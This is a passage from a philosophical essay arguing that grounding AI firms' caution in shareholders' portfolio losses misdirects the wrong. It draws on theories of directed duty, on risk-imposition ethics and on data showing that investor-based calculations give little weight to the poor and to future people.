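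Thompson, in *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, imagines that Sylvia is just ahead of you on the waiting list for law school. Everyone agrees that you may not kill her to get her place. Most people think that you also may not kill her for her organs, even to save five patients, or to stop a tyrant who will otherwise murder several people. Thompson's explanation is that you have a duty to Sylvia in particular and she has a right against you, not that one murder is a worse event than several deaths. Philosophers call this a directed duty, which is a duty owed to a particular person or group who is wronged if you break it.

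Thompson contrasts "X wronged Y by doing A" with "X did wrong in doing A", which mentions no other person. If you lie to get rid of somebody who asks you an unjustly intrusive question, you may have reason to be ashamed, but you don't seem to have wronged the questioner, who is "the occasion, not the victim" of your lapse.

A theory can correctly identify which acts are wrong and still fail to capture this distinction. Thompson recalls an objection that the philosophers A. I. Melden and T. M. Scanlon made to John Rawls's account of promises. Rawls held, roughly, that people who benefit from the practice of promising must do what the practice requires. If I promise to drive you to hospital and don't turn up, I have let down everybody who takes part in the practice. But you have a complaint against me that the others don't, and Rawls's account doesn't explain it.

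Darwall (2013) describes this special complaint in *Bipolar Obligation*. The person I promised can hold me to the promise or release me from it. If I break it, she can demand an apology or compensation, and she can forgive me. Other people may criticise me, but they can't do these things for her. Darwall compares her position with that of a victim in civil law, who decides whether to sue, whereas in criminal law the state decides whether to prosecute.

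Promises create duties between people who have dealt with each other. Prichard thought that some duties need no past dealings, and R. Jay Wallace argues in his book *The Moral Nexus* (2019) that we can owe directed duties to strangers too. In an interview for the American Philosophical Association blog's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2019), he gives the example that you owe it to strangers on a pavement not to block their way, although you have never met them or promised them anything. He adds that duties can't all come from agreements, because an agreement binds people only if they already have a duty to keep it.

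Kumar's (2020) review of Wallace's *The Moral Nexus* explains how Wallace determines what strangers can claim. Wallace asks whether a principle that permits some kind of conduct could be justified to each person whose interests it affects. If someone has good enough grounds to reject every principle that permits the conduct, she has a claim that others refrain from it. A firm that endangers her therefore needs a justification that takes account of her interests, and showing that someone else benefited doesn't provide one.

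### The misdirection objection

If people have such claims, the portfolio argument faces an objection that applies even when its advice is right:

1. A firm that risks people's lives without adequate justification wrongs those people.
2. When conduct is wrong because it wrongs someone, a correct explanation of the fault must refer to that person's claim.
3. The portfolio argument explains the fault by a loss to shareholders.

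Therefore the portfolio argument, taken as the moral ground for restraint, names the wrong victim, even when its verdict is correct.

Suppose Aster releases its model, which causes an accident at a chemical plant and kills 3,000 people in the nearby town. The directors want to make amends. If they did wrong only because shareholders lost money, they should apologize to the pension funds that hold Aster's shares and compensate them for their losses. The trustees could then forgive the firm, and it would have nothing left to answer for. The dead would only be the occasion for the wrong rather than its victims, like Thompson's intrusive questioner.

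Hardly anybody would accept that the firm owes its apology to investors. The survivors and the bereaved families have the first claim to it, and no pension trustee can forgive the firm on their behalf. The conditionality argument depended on a case in which investors' interests changed, but this objection holds even if restraint had always been the profitable choice, because the apology would still go to the wrong people.

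### Kant on cruelty to animals

Kant's account of cruelty to animals is a well-known precedent in moral philosophy for a correct verdict with a misdirected explanation. He condemned killing animals painfully, working them beyond their strength and experimenting on them out of mere curiosity. But he held that human beings have duties only to human beings. In his view, cruelty to animals dulls a sympathy that is useful in our relations with other people, so a man who beats his dog fails in a duty to himself. Kant thought that even gratitude to an old dog for its long service was, strictly, part of this duty to oneself, and that anyone who believed it was owed to the dog had mistaken a duty *with regard to* the dog for a duty *to* the dog.

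Cholbi, in *A direct Kantian duty to animals*, thinks modern readers will find many of Kant's conclusions plausible but his explanation hard to accept, because it makes the animal incidental to the wrong. Arthur Schopenhauer had already objected that genuine morality is "outraged" by the idea that animals are mere things, in a passage quoted in *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (2014). In Cholbi's view, Kant reverses the explanation, and beating a dog misuses our moral agency because it wrongs the dog.

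The portfolio argument has the same structure if we treat it as the moral ground for restraint. Managers then have a duty regarding the public, but they owe it to investors. The order of explanation also seems backwards in the same way. Investors would lose so much in a catastrophe partly because it would kill the people who do the work, buy the products and repay the loans.

Kant at least had a reason for holding that we owe no duties to animals. He thought that a duty to someone is a constraint that comes from that being's will, and that animals have no rational will. Korsgaard (2012), in *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights*, replies that his conclusion doesn't follow from his own premises. When we choose to pursue what is good for us, we treat it as worth pursuing, and so we treat ourselves as mattering. Kant assumed that we claim to matter as rational beings who can make moral laws, but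 Korsgaard argues that we claim to matter as beings for whom things can be good or bad, as animals are too.

Philosophers still argue about whether she is right, but the dispute doesn't help the portfolio argument. The townspeople had rational wills, so Kant would have said Aster owed its duty to them. He thought we owe no duties directly to dogs because they lack rational wills. Somebody who grounds restraint in investors' losses treats the townspeople the same way, without that reason.

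### Shareholders with full insurance

Suppose instead that Aster's model could cause a disaster that would kill 50,000 people in one region and reduce the value of its shareholders' other holdings by $2 billion. The shareholders have already paid for insurance that would cover the full $2 billion, and they own no shares in the insurer, so the disaster would cost them nothing.

The policy removes the shareholders' loss but does nothing for the people in the region, who have the same claim against Aster as they did before the shareholders bought the policy. If the disaster happens, Aster will still be responsible for 50,000 deaths, even if the insurer compensates every shareholder in full.

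A universal owner can't buy this kind of policy against a global catastrophe, which would probably ruin the insurer as well. But investors can insure against regional disasters. A made-up case can also show why an act is wrong even if nobody could arrange the case in practice.

Without the policy, the shareholders would have lost $2 billion. Would Aster have wronged them too? They bought shares knowing that shares can fall, they stood to profit if the model succeeded, and they could have sold. The people in the region had none of these choices. So investors accept much of their financial risk in a way that bystanders don't.

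But investors can accept only the risks they know about. If the directors have test results showing the danger and tell shareholders the model is safe, they wrong the shareholders by deceiving them, even if the model never fails and the share price rises. And while a fund manager may take on the risk knowingly, a nurse whose employer enrols her in a pension scheme may never have heard of Aster.

These claims are real, but they concern honest information and careful management of savings. A shareholder who lives in the region also has a claim that Aster not risk her life without good reason. Even if she accepted a refund for the deception, she could still rightly complain about the danger.

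### Morality without directed duties

Supporters of moral theories without directed duties (duties owed to particular people) can reject the objection's talk of victims. Darwall discusses one such theory, rule consequentialism, which says we should follow whatever rules have the best results. The best rules about promises probably let the person who receives a promise insist on it or waive it. But on this view we follow the rules because they are useful, and we don't ultimately owe it to that person to follow them.

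A rule consequentialist would still find the portfolio argument misdirected, because investors' losses are only a small part of the harm that rules permitting reckless releases would do. A utilitarian may even say that the firm wronged a particular victim, because the harm to that victim is part of what made the act wrong.

Wallace argues that consequentialists can't explain why a moral requirement rules out an option, while an ordinary reason only counts against it. He also thinks they can't explain why moral failings give other people a basis for blame. According to the University of Passau's *Neuerscheinung zur deliberativen Signifikanz moralischer Pflichten*, the philosopher Lukas Naegeli rejects the first argument. He thinks that philosophers who trace obligations to ordinary reasons can either explain the special force of obligations or show that it is an illusion.

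Kumar has more sympathy for Wallace's approach but doubts that every wrong of this sort has a victim with a claim. He thinks a rich person who gives nothing to relieve poverty acts wrongly without wronging any particular poor person. The poor can still hold her to account, because she could not justify her conduct to them. If the same is true of catastrophic risk, perhaps no individual has a claim against Aster. Aster would still have to justify its conduct to the people it endangers, and it could not do so by citing the gains to its owners' portfolios.

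Darwall also thinks Wallace goes too far. In *Why Obligations Can't Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down*, he distinguishes the victim's authority to hold a wrongdoer to account from the authority that anyone has as a member of the moral community. Shareholders can use the second kind, so a pension fund, like an employee or a passer-by, is entitled to object to Aster's recklessness towards the public even if it hasn't lost money.

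A defender of the portfolio argument can also reply that a reason can be incomplete without being mistaken. Investors' losses are real, and a full list of a catastrophe's harms would include them. This reply works for someone who counts the losses as one reason for restraint among others, but not for someone who treats them as the moral ground for it.

### When nothing goes wrong

The misdirection objection assumes that a firm can wrong people by risking their lives, but most risks come to nothing. In August 2025, just before OpenAI released GPT-5, the Swedish mathematician Häggström argued in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) that the leading AI companies were taking a morally impermissible risk with everybody's lives. No catastrophe followed the release later that month. Even if the release was as reckless as he feared, it is not obvious that OpenAI wronged anyone.

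The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that people can have a complaint about being put at risk even if they are never injured, because the risk takes away safe options and so reduces their autonomy. If I dig a hidden pit on one of the paths through a wood, you have fewer safe routes, even if you happen to take another path. You could still avoid the wood, but nobody could avoid an AI system that threatened everyone on Earth, so every option they had would carry the risk.

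Tom Parr and Adam Slavny, in *What's Wrong with Risk?* (2019), raise two objections to accounts like this. First, if the laws of nature fix everything that happens, a risk that came to nothing was never going to hurt anyone, and it is hard to see which safe option the person lost. They also think that whatever makes an act wrong should help to explain why it is wrong to risk doing it. Killing is wrong mainly because of what it does to the victim, and the loss of some safe options seems a strangely minor substitute for that in explaining why it is wrong to risk a death.

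Wallace's theory avoids both problems. As Kumar explains it, an agent wrongs people when it fails to give their claims their proper place in deciding what to do, whatever happens to them afterwards. A board that ignores the public's safety therefore wrongs the public when it votes. The awkward consequence is that if a careful board and a careless board released equally dangerous models, only the careless one would wrong anybody. Wallace could answer that a board which gave the public's claims their proper weight would rarely release such a model.

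None of these accounts can forbid all risk. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, and he wouldn't object to a model with a 10⁻³⁰ probability of ending civilisation. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8 billion × 0.000001, or 8,000. He thinks that figure deserves very serious weight, but he doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

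The same figure is a problem for directed duties. Each person faces only a one-in-a-million chance of death, which gives them only a weak complaint, and the benefits they get from a useful product might easily outweigh it. If we compare complaints one person at a time, the release may look acceptable despite the 8,000 expected deaths. We probably need a further duty based on total expected deaths, and that duty may not be owed to anyone in particular.

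This difficulty shrinks as the probability of harm rises. Häggström reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25% in 2023. That estimate was for AI development as a whole, not one model, but a person who faces even a tenth of that risk has a serious complaint of her own.

### The taxi driver and the chief executive

Häggström asks the reader to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the annoyed driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would say no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, deciding whether to release GPT-5. Unlike the driver, Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might risk.

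The other two differences he mentions are that nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe and that the stakes are vastly greater. He thinks all three differences strengthen Altman's obligation to hold back. The difference in stakes is less clear-cut than the other two, because a powerful AI system could also do far more good than saving five minutes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses, would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction from AI, partly because he hopes AI would protect us from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

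Even if Aaronson has the right number, the taxi driver couldn't settle the matter by doing the calculation himself. Darwall explains why with an imaginary society borrowed from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. People there think it wrong to step on somebody's foot unless that person doesn't mind, but they have no concept of giving permission. They treat other people's preferences as facts to take into account. A person who consents, however, uses an authority over her own claim that nobody else has. So a firm can't obtain the public's consent from a survey or from how many people use its products.

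However, requiring everyone's consent would be hopeless. Häggström cites the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that if every affected person had a veto, nobody could carry out a large engineering project. Hansson thinks we shouldn't call an arrangement without vetoes informed consent, because individuals can't opt out. Häggström therefore proposes collective democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He says we have had nothing like this.

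Collective consent gives each person less than the taxi driver offered. If your relatives outvote you and the driver jumps the bridge, you have reason to feel wronged. We accept majority decisions about road building and air pollution, where refusing to decide would also endanger people, but those decisions rarely risk everyone's life. The firm could justify itself to the people who were outvoted much better with a fair vote than with a board resolution, though perhaps not completely.

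Benefits can make it easier to justify exposing people to a risk without their consent. Drivers endanger each other every day, but most of them are better off with roads than without. The justification is weaker when one group gets most of the benefit and another bears most of the danger. Even when the same person gets both, the benefit doesn't always justify the risk. A surgeon may not perform a risky operation on a patient who has refused it, even if the odds favour the patient.

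Compensation helps mainly with losses that money can replace. A firm can pay to rebuild a house, but it can't compensate someone who died in it, and after extinction nobody would be left to pay. A firm could in principle pay people in advance for bearing a risk, but a payment settles a claim only if the person accepts it on those terms, so compensation still requires consent.

### Who is exposed and who is responsible

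*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an expert survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, reports that the people with the most at stake in AI are mostly not the people in charge of it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks, in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable each of seven types of actor was to a risk and how responsible each was for addressing it.

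| Type of actor | Typical vulnerability | Typical responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public affected by AI | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 3–4 | 4–5 |

The table gives the median ratings across most of the risks. Experts rated AI users about as vulnerable as the rest of the public, and governments, regulators and standards bodies about as responsible as the developers. One expert explained the public's low responsibility rating by saying that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

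The panel may have been more worried about AI than other experts. Some members volunteered, 79% came from Europe or North America, and members rated only risks in their own areas of expertise. That casts more doubt on their estimates of how likely a catastrophe is than on the broad pattern in the table. But "responsibility" in this survey combined an actor's obligation to act, its ability to reduce the risk, and its part in causing it, so a high rating doesn't by itself establish that developers owe a duty to each person at risk.

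Investors were not among the seven types of actor the panel rated, but the ratings for developers give some idea of investors' position. Saeri and colleagues attribute developers' vulnerability to liability, damaged reputations and regulation, while users and the public bear the direct harms. An AI firm's shareholders share in the developer's losses. Diversified shareholders have more at stake, since the panel also rated finance among the most vulnerable sectors, but these are still losses on investments.

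Saeri and colleagues note that in dangerous industries, it is normal for the people most at risk to be different from those responsible for preventing harm. Airline passengers are most at risk in a crash, while manufacturers, engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing one. Mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give those responsible a strong reason to protect passengers. The researchers describe comparable arrangements for AI as "nascent or absent", which leaves the people most exposed with little recourse against the firms that endanger them.

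## People who own no shares and the global poor

People with little recourse against an AI firm may be safer if its investors are cautious, because a delay that protects a pension fund's holdings also protects people who have never owned a share. How far it protects them depends on how much the value of the fund's portfolio depends on them.

A person counts by proxy when somebody considers her interests only so far as they affect someone else, whose interests count directly. A landlord treats his tenants this way if he repairs the heating only when cold tenants threaten to leave. This works well enough for tenants who can afford to move, but a tenant who can't afford to leave stays cold, even though she may need the heating more than her neighbours do.

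In a portfolio calculation, investors' wealth counts directly, and everything else counts only through its effect on that wealth. If a software engineer in San Francisco dies in a disaster, her employer loses her work, shops lose a customer and her bank may lose money on her mortgage. Diversified investors own parts of all these companies, so her death costs them something. The death of a farmer in Chad who eats what he grows costs them almost nothing. Both people lose their lives, but the engineer's death counts for more because she earned more, spent more and borrowed from a listed bank.

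### Who owns shares, and where

In Gallup polls since 2023, an average of 62% of Americans have said they own shares, either directly or through mutual funds and retirement accounts, up from a low of 52% in 2013 and 2016. The latest figure, for April 2026, is 58%, according to an investing guide on the website of the radio station KBEW 98 Country. So about four in ten American adults own no shares.

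Share ownership also rises steeply with income. 24/7 Wall St.'s *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (2026) gives figures from the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances. Only 34% of families in the bottom half by income owned any shares, compared with 95% in the top tenth. Among families that owned shares, the median holding was $12,600 in the bottom half and $608,000 in the top tenth. If a catastrophe wiped 60% off the value of all shares, the median owner in the bottom half would lose $7,560 and the median owner in the top tenth would lose $364,800. A calculation that adds up investors' losses would give the richer family's loss 48 times the weight of the poorer family's, even if the poorer family needed the money more.

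No standard database measures share ownership worldwide. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, estimates that the Gini coefficient of share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92, on a scale from 0 (everyone owns the same amount) to 1 (one person owns everything). He starts from 0.89 for wealth of all kinds and raises it slightly because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, for example, the richest 1% own about 35% of all wealth but 54% of listed shares. A world in which 9% of people owned equal amounts and everyone else owned nothing would have a Gini coefficient of 0.91.

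Shareholders' wealth counts directly, while everyone else counts indirectly, to a degree that depends on where companies do business. *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita 2023) measures this for BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds, which together held $1.4 trillion. It compares each region's share of the world's population and output with its share of the funds' assets, by market value, and of the revenues of the companies they hold.

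| Region | World population | World output | Fund assets | Company revenues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America and Europe | 14% | 51% | 85% | 66% |
| China | 18% | 17% | 3% | 12% |
| India | 18% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Africa and the Middle East | 26% | 7% | 1% | 3% |
| Latin America | 8% | 5% | under 1% | 4% |
| Rest of the world | 15% | 16% | 10% | 14% |

India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people and 15% of its output, but account for less than 3% of the funds' assets and 8% of the revenues of the companies the funds hold. Revenue is the fairer measure, because an American company that sells soap in Lagos has sales to lose there. Funds that specialise in poorer countries don't narrow the gap much. The companies in BlackRock's main emerging-markets fund get 46% of their revenues from China and only 9% from India, Africa and the Middle East combined.

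Saudi Arabia and its rich neighbours raise the average for Africa and the Middle East, so a low-income country such as Chad almost certainly has less weight per person than the table's figure for the region.

### Two disasters with equal deaths

We can use these figures to apply the portfolio test to two hypothetical disasters. The rule for converting deaths into financial losses is also hypothetical.

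Suppose an AI system could help cause a disaster that kills a million people, either in a rich financial centre or in a low-income African country. A $100 billion pension fund holds the same mix of companies as BlackRock's thirty funds. Assume that each region supports a share of the fund's value equal to its share of revenues, and that everyone in a region contributes equally to that region's share. The world has about 8 billion people.

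| | Rich financial centre | Low-income country |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1 million | 1 million |
| Part of the fund that the region supports | $66 billion | $3 billion |
| People in the region | 1.12 billion | 2.08 billion |
| Fund value per person | $59 | $1.44 |
| Loss to the fund | $59 million | $1.4 million |
| Value of cutting the risk by one percentage point | $590,000 | $14,000 |

If a safeguard would cost the fund $100,000 and cut the risk by one percentage point, the fund should ask for it when the deaths would be in the financial centre and oppose it when they would be in the low-income country. About 41 million people would have to die in the low-income country for the fund to lose as much as it would from a million deaths in the financial centre.

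The true gap is probably wider. The destruction of a financial centre would frighten investors everywhere, and if that took just 1% off the whole fund's value, the loss would rise to more than $1 billion, over 700 times the loss from the other disaster. Investors can also move their money out of a country after a disaster, while its residents usually can't move away.

Some disasters in poor countries would cost investors more than this rule implies. An epidemic might spread to rich countries, or a disaster might close mines that supply the world's battery makers. But investors would then give more weight to the people who live near the mines than to an equal number of equally poor people in the next province, only because of the minerals.

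A defender of the portfolio argument can reply that the disasters AI researchers fear most would not stay in one region. If an AI system threatened to kill everyone, investors could not save their own wealth without also saving the farmer in Chad, whatever weight they gave him. This is right about extinction, and it is the best reason to think that investors' caution protects the poor. But some catastrophes would fall mostly on one part of the world, and a firm with a limited safety budget has to choose which dangers to work on first. Suppose Aster's model could help someone design a wheat disease or a cassava disease, and Aster can afford to block only one of these uses this year. Cassava is a staple for hundreds of millions of people in Africa, but large companies trade far less of it than wheat. The portfolio test would probably favour protecting wheat, even if the cassava disease would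 starve more people.

### Undercounting, zero weight and perverse weight

In the two disasters, people in the low-income country are undercounted. They count for something because they buy phone credit, soap and medicine, but only about a fortieth as much as people in North America and Europe.

Wealth also skews more ordinary calculations. When economists value a safeguard by what people would pay for it, they give more weight to the rich, who can pay more for the same improvement in their lives. Economists can correct for this by giving extra weight to poor people's losses, as some have done for climate damage. An investor who made the same correction would no longer be calculating the effect on their own portfolio.

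People who own no shares have almost no weight, or none, in a calculation based on investor self-interest. Tallarita gives the example of small farmers, who grow 90% of Nigeria's rice, wheat, cocoa and cotton and work more than 70% of the cropland in several countries in Africa and the Pacific. Stock indices don't include their farms, so a drought that ruined them could leave an index fund's returns unchanged. Farmers who sell cocoa or cotton have a little weight because those crops reach listed companies, but those who grow food for their own families have practically none.

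A person has perverse weight when her loss raises investors' returns. An insurer that sells annuities, which pay customers an income for life, makes more money when the customers die sooner, and so does a fund that owns the insurer. Labour-saving technology can have the same effect if a worker's lost wages become her employer's profits. Tallarita's own example is a merger that lets two companies raise their prices. Customers lose and shareholders gain, so an index fund that owns both companies has a financial reason to approve the merger. He cites an estimate by the economists Florian Ederer and Bruno Pellegrino that the growth of large investors' stakes across many companies between 1994 and 2018 moved a great deal of welfare from consumers to producers.

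Giving more weight to revenue lost in poor countries would fix only the undercounting of deaths there. If a million deaths in a low-income African country cost companies about a fortieth as much revenue as a million in a financial centre, a fund could give the two roughly equal weight by counting each dollar lost in Africa forty times. A subsistence farmer whose death costs companies no revenue would still count for nothing. And if an insurer gains $5,000 from a customer's early death, the same weighting would turn that into a gain of $200,000.

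### Why climate losses in poor countries barely register

Tallarita collected his figures to test the financial case that Condon, Gordon and others make for climate stewardship. Condon's calculation for BlackRock started from worldwide climate damage, while Tallarita asks where it would fall.

He cites a study by José-Luis Cruz and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, who estimate that without climate policies, productivity would fall by 19% on average by 2200. It would fall by up to 60% in parts of Africa, India, Brazil and the Middle East, and would double in parts of Alaska, northern Canada and northern Russia. The economist Richard Tol has estimated that 30.4% of the worldwide cost of carbon emissions falls on Africa, 23.9% on India and 0.6% on the United States. A fund that earns most of its revenues in North America and Europe would therefore miss most of the damage.

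Tallarita then assumes, in investors' favour, that companies bear the full social cost of climate change wherever they operate, in proportion to their revenues there. Even so, the thirty BlackRock funds would bear less than half of their "fair share" of the cost, meaning what they would bear if their revenues were spread across countries as world output is.

This result depends partly on Tol's estimates, and economists disagree widely about them. William Nordhaus, whose model Condon used, put Africa's share of the cost at only 3% and that of the United States at 15%. Tallarita chose Tol's figures because they cover many more countries than most. He acknowledges that the only comparable set, by Katharine Ricke and colleagues, would somewhat reduce the funds' bias but not remove it.

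Tallarita probably understates the problem in other ways. He cites research projecting that climate change will harm poor countries largely through deaths, and rich countries largely through the cost of adapting. Deaths among people who buy little barely reduce company revenues. Companies can also escape damage that their neighbours can't. A multinational can move a factory to a cooler country or an office away from the coast, while the people who live near the old office still lose their homes when it floods. Tallarita says index funds would have a reason to support a measure that protected large companies from climate change but hurt consumers.

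Investors may still lose a lot from climate change. Waidelich, Klaaßen and Steffen (2025) modelled the losses to two broad stock indices, one for developed countries and one for emerging markets, including the effect of climate tipping points. With moderate emissions, they estimated an expected loss of 1% to 15%, depending on the index and on how they estimated damage. A 15% loss would give investors a strong incentive to cut emissions, but it wouldn't change how much weight their calculation gives each person. The funds would still have little financial reason to prefer a measure that saved farmers in Chad over one that saved offices in Miami.

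Tallarita's standard of a fair share also favours people in richer regions. In a fund whose revenues matched world output, each person in North America and Europe would still have about fourteen times the weight of each person in Africa and the Middle East, because output per person is about fourteen times higher. An investor could correct the funds' bias towards rich countries by buying different shares, but no choice of shares would give everyone equal weight.

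### Bostrom's reply: compared to what?

If poor people count for little because they own little, an obvious response is to let more of them own shares. Bostrom proposes something close to this in his "open global investment" model. He is asking who should own and govern the companies that develop AGI, not defending the portfolio argument. He thinks ordinary corporations open to investors worldwide would do better than the realistic alternatives.

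In the fullest version of the model, one publicly traded company develops AGI. Anyone in the world can buy its shares, and so can governments, including rivals of the United States, perhaps up to 20% per country. Ideally, charities and other non-profits with a duty to benefit humanity hold a significant stake. The host government regulates the company and can stop it from releasing unsafe products, but promises not to seize it. Bostrom also allows for a version with several competing companies, and has described the model as "basically the status quo", or at least as something the status quo roughly resembles.

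His main argument about fairness compares share ownership with a national project. If the United States took over AGI development and gave every American an equal stake, the 95.8% of the world's population who are not American would own nothing, and the Gini coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. That is higher than his estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership, even though he generously assumes that Americans would share equally and keep democratic control. Taxes on a shareholder-owned company's profits would widen the gap, because governments in many countries would collect them and spend some of the revenue on people who own no shares.

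Bostrom concedes that "populations in lower-income countries would have very little influence per person". He calls this unfortunate but thinks they would probably have even less under a US-only project or a private company. Governments, religious organisations and charities could buy shares for people too poor to buy their own, and let them decide democratically how to vote those shares.

This is a strong reply to anyone who would reject investor ownership because it is unequal and then hand AGI to one government. But Bostrom's Gini comparison matters less to the very poor than it seems to. A coefficient of 0.96 could describe a world in which about 4% of people own everything equally, and 0.91 one in which 9% do, but the farmer in Chad owns nothing in either. The coefficient also measures share ownership, and votes may be much more concentrated. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares,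 with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If founders held 1% of the shares, all in the top class, and the public held the rest in the bottom class, the founders would have 91% of the votes (1,000 out of 1,099). He says the numbers are only illustrative and voting rights should ideally be widely spread too.

*Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* collects other criticisms of the model, along with Bostrom's answers. Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk, objects that the model would reward the founders and early investors of AI companies for increasing the risk of extinction. Bostrom answers that our economy doesn't generally tax people for increasing that risk, and that it might be wrong to punish them financially for acting within the existing rules. He would accept higher taxes on very large gains, but not taxes close to 100%, and he thinks moral praise and blame are better suited to judging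 what people have done.

Dai's objection is a particular problem for the idea that charities could buy shares for the poor. Unless someone donates the shares, a charity has to buy them from existing owners, who may include those same founders, or from the company, which can use the money to build AI faster. Money meant for the poor would go to people who endanger them, in return for a small say in how much danger they face. It is strange to have to pay for a say in whether someone may risk your life, though the money could still be well spent if the votes prevented a catastrophe.

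Other critics doubt that the plan is workable. China restricts foreign investment, and the US government may be unable to credibly promise that it won't seize an AI company. According to the same summary, Bostrom replies that these obstacles affect how likely his model is to happen, but not how desirable it is. He also notes that foreigners still buy American bonds, which suggests that they trust the country's financial promises. His first reply is hard to reconcile with his own method, since he rates a UN-run project lower partly because governments may never agree to it. Critics also complain that the model does nothing to pause AI development or to stop an AI system that acts against human wishes. Bostrom says that it could be extended to deal with most such problems but concedes that a pause would need a different plan.

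Bostrom's question "compared to what?" helps us choose between institutions, but it doesn't explain why it is wrong to endanger people who own no shares. Somebody could accept that open investment is the best arrangement available and still hold that the company owes caution directly to those people. Bostrom's model is compatible with this view, because he doesn't expect share ownership alone to protect everybody. He gives governments most of the work of protecting consumers and helping workers who lose their jobs.

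He also suggests that the gains from AGI could be so vast that ownership hardly matters. If one slightly generous investor ended up with a thousand galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, he writes, every living person could have ten solar systems. He admits this may not happen. Even if it did, only survivors would receive the gift, and a disaster before then could have killed millions.

### If everyone owned shares

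If the proposal were taken to its limit, so that all 8 billion people owned an equal part of every company, it would do a great deal of good. Poor people would receive dividends and votes, and a crash in share prices would no longer hurt mainly the rich. Because poor people would have more to spend, companies would earn more from them and lose more if they died. Undercounting would shrink, and even subsistence farmers would begin to have some weight as customers.

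But the portfolio test would still count lives, even those of shareholders, only by their effect on share prices. When a shareholder dies, her heirs inherit her shares, and the portfolio loses only what her death costs the companies in it. If the farmer were given a share and died in a disaster the same day, the disaster would count for as little in the test as it would have if the farmer had owned nothing.

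Equal ownership would not remove perverse weight either. Suppose the world's 8 billion people own equal shares in all companies, and those companies raise prices in a way that costs consumers $10 billion and adds $8 billion to profits. On average, each person pays $1.25 more and receives $1 in dividends, ending up 25 cents worse off. But the world's portfolio is worth more, so a manager who has promised to maximise its value ought to approve the price rise, even though it harms the owners.

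The owners could vote against the price rise, since they would notice that it made them poorer. Votes can reflect interests that share prices leave out, which is the best argument for spreading ownership widely. But a vote protects a minority only if the majority cares about that minority. If releasing a dangerous model would earn each of 8 billion owners $10 and endanger only the 100,000 people in one valley, the other owners could approve the release, and the people in the valley would receive the same $10 as everyone else.

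The conditionality argument also applies to share ownership. If the farmer sold his shares to pay a hospital bill, Aster's model would be just as dangerous to him as before.

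## Future people and the loss of everything

Nobody can give shares today to a woman who will be born in 2150, as a donor could to the farmer in Chad. She can't vote at an annual meeting or complain to a trustee. Investors will consider her interests only if they are institutions that expect to last into her lifetime or people who care about descendants.

### Long-lived funds and heirs

Some investors plan for people who don't exist yet. A university endowment funds teaching for as long as the university lasts, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund invests oil revenue for current and future generations. The economist James Tobin wrote in 1974 that an endowment's trustees are "the guardians of the future against the claims of the present". If a catastrophe in 2100 would leave no money for scholarships in 2150, those trustees have a financial reason to want restraint now.

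Even an 80-year-old with a private account has some financial reason to care about a catastrophe that would come after her death. A share is a claim on all of a company's later profits, and she may want to sell hers to somebody younger, who will pay less if he expects a catastrophe.

But funds serve their own beneficiaries. Norway's fund holds money for future Norwegians, and a university endowment holds it for future students. A girl born in Chad in 2150 will probably be neither, so her interests count only through theirs, as the farmer's do today.

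Investors also care about their children. The economist Robert Barro showed in 1974 that if parents care about their children's wellbeing, and those children care about their own children's, a family can plan its finances as if it would live forever. But the concern weakens with each generation. If every parent gives a child's wellbeing half the weight of their own, a grandchild's gets a quarter and that of a descendant ten generations away gets 1/1,024. That descendant will also have up to 1,023 other ancestors from the investor's generation, so she is hardly more the investor's heir than anyone else's.

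Family concern also leaves out other people's descendants. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit accepted that we may favour people close to us when we give benefits, but denied that we may give strangers less weight when we inflict grave harm.

### How discounting shrinks a distant loss

Investors treat money as worth less the later it arrives. At an annual discount rate r, a loss L that is t years away counts today as L/(1 + r)ᵗ. A loss of 100 shrinks like this:

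| Years until the loss | At 3% | At 5% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55 | 38 | 26 |
| 50 | 23 | 8.7 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 0.27 | 0.006 | 0.0001 |

Raising the annual discount rate from 3% to 7% makes a loss a century away count for about one forty-fifth as much, and nobody knows which rate is right for a loss that distant.

The same arithmetic limits what the 80-year-old can learn from share prices. Suppose profits grow by 2% a year and investors discount them at 7%. A company's profits from more than a century from now then make up (1.02/1.07)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.8%, of its value today. If investors learned for certain that humanity would die out in exactly a hundred years, and nothing else changed before then, share prices should fall by less than 1%. Trustees of a perpetual endowment who discount at market rates would have little more reason than she does to worry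 about 2150.

### Discounting money and discounting wellbeing

Discounting future money makes sense because savings grow. If savings earn 3% a year, $5.20 set aside today becomes $100 in a century, so spending $20 now to prevent a $100 loss then would be wasteful. This reasoning assumes that money can make up for the loss and that somebody will be alive to receive it.

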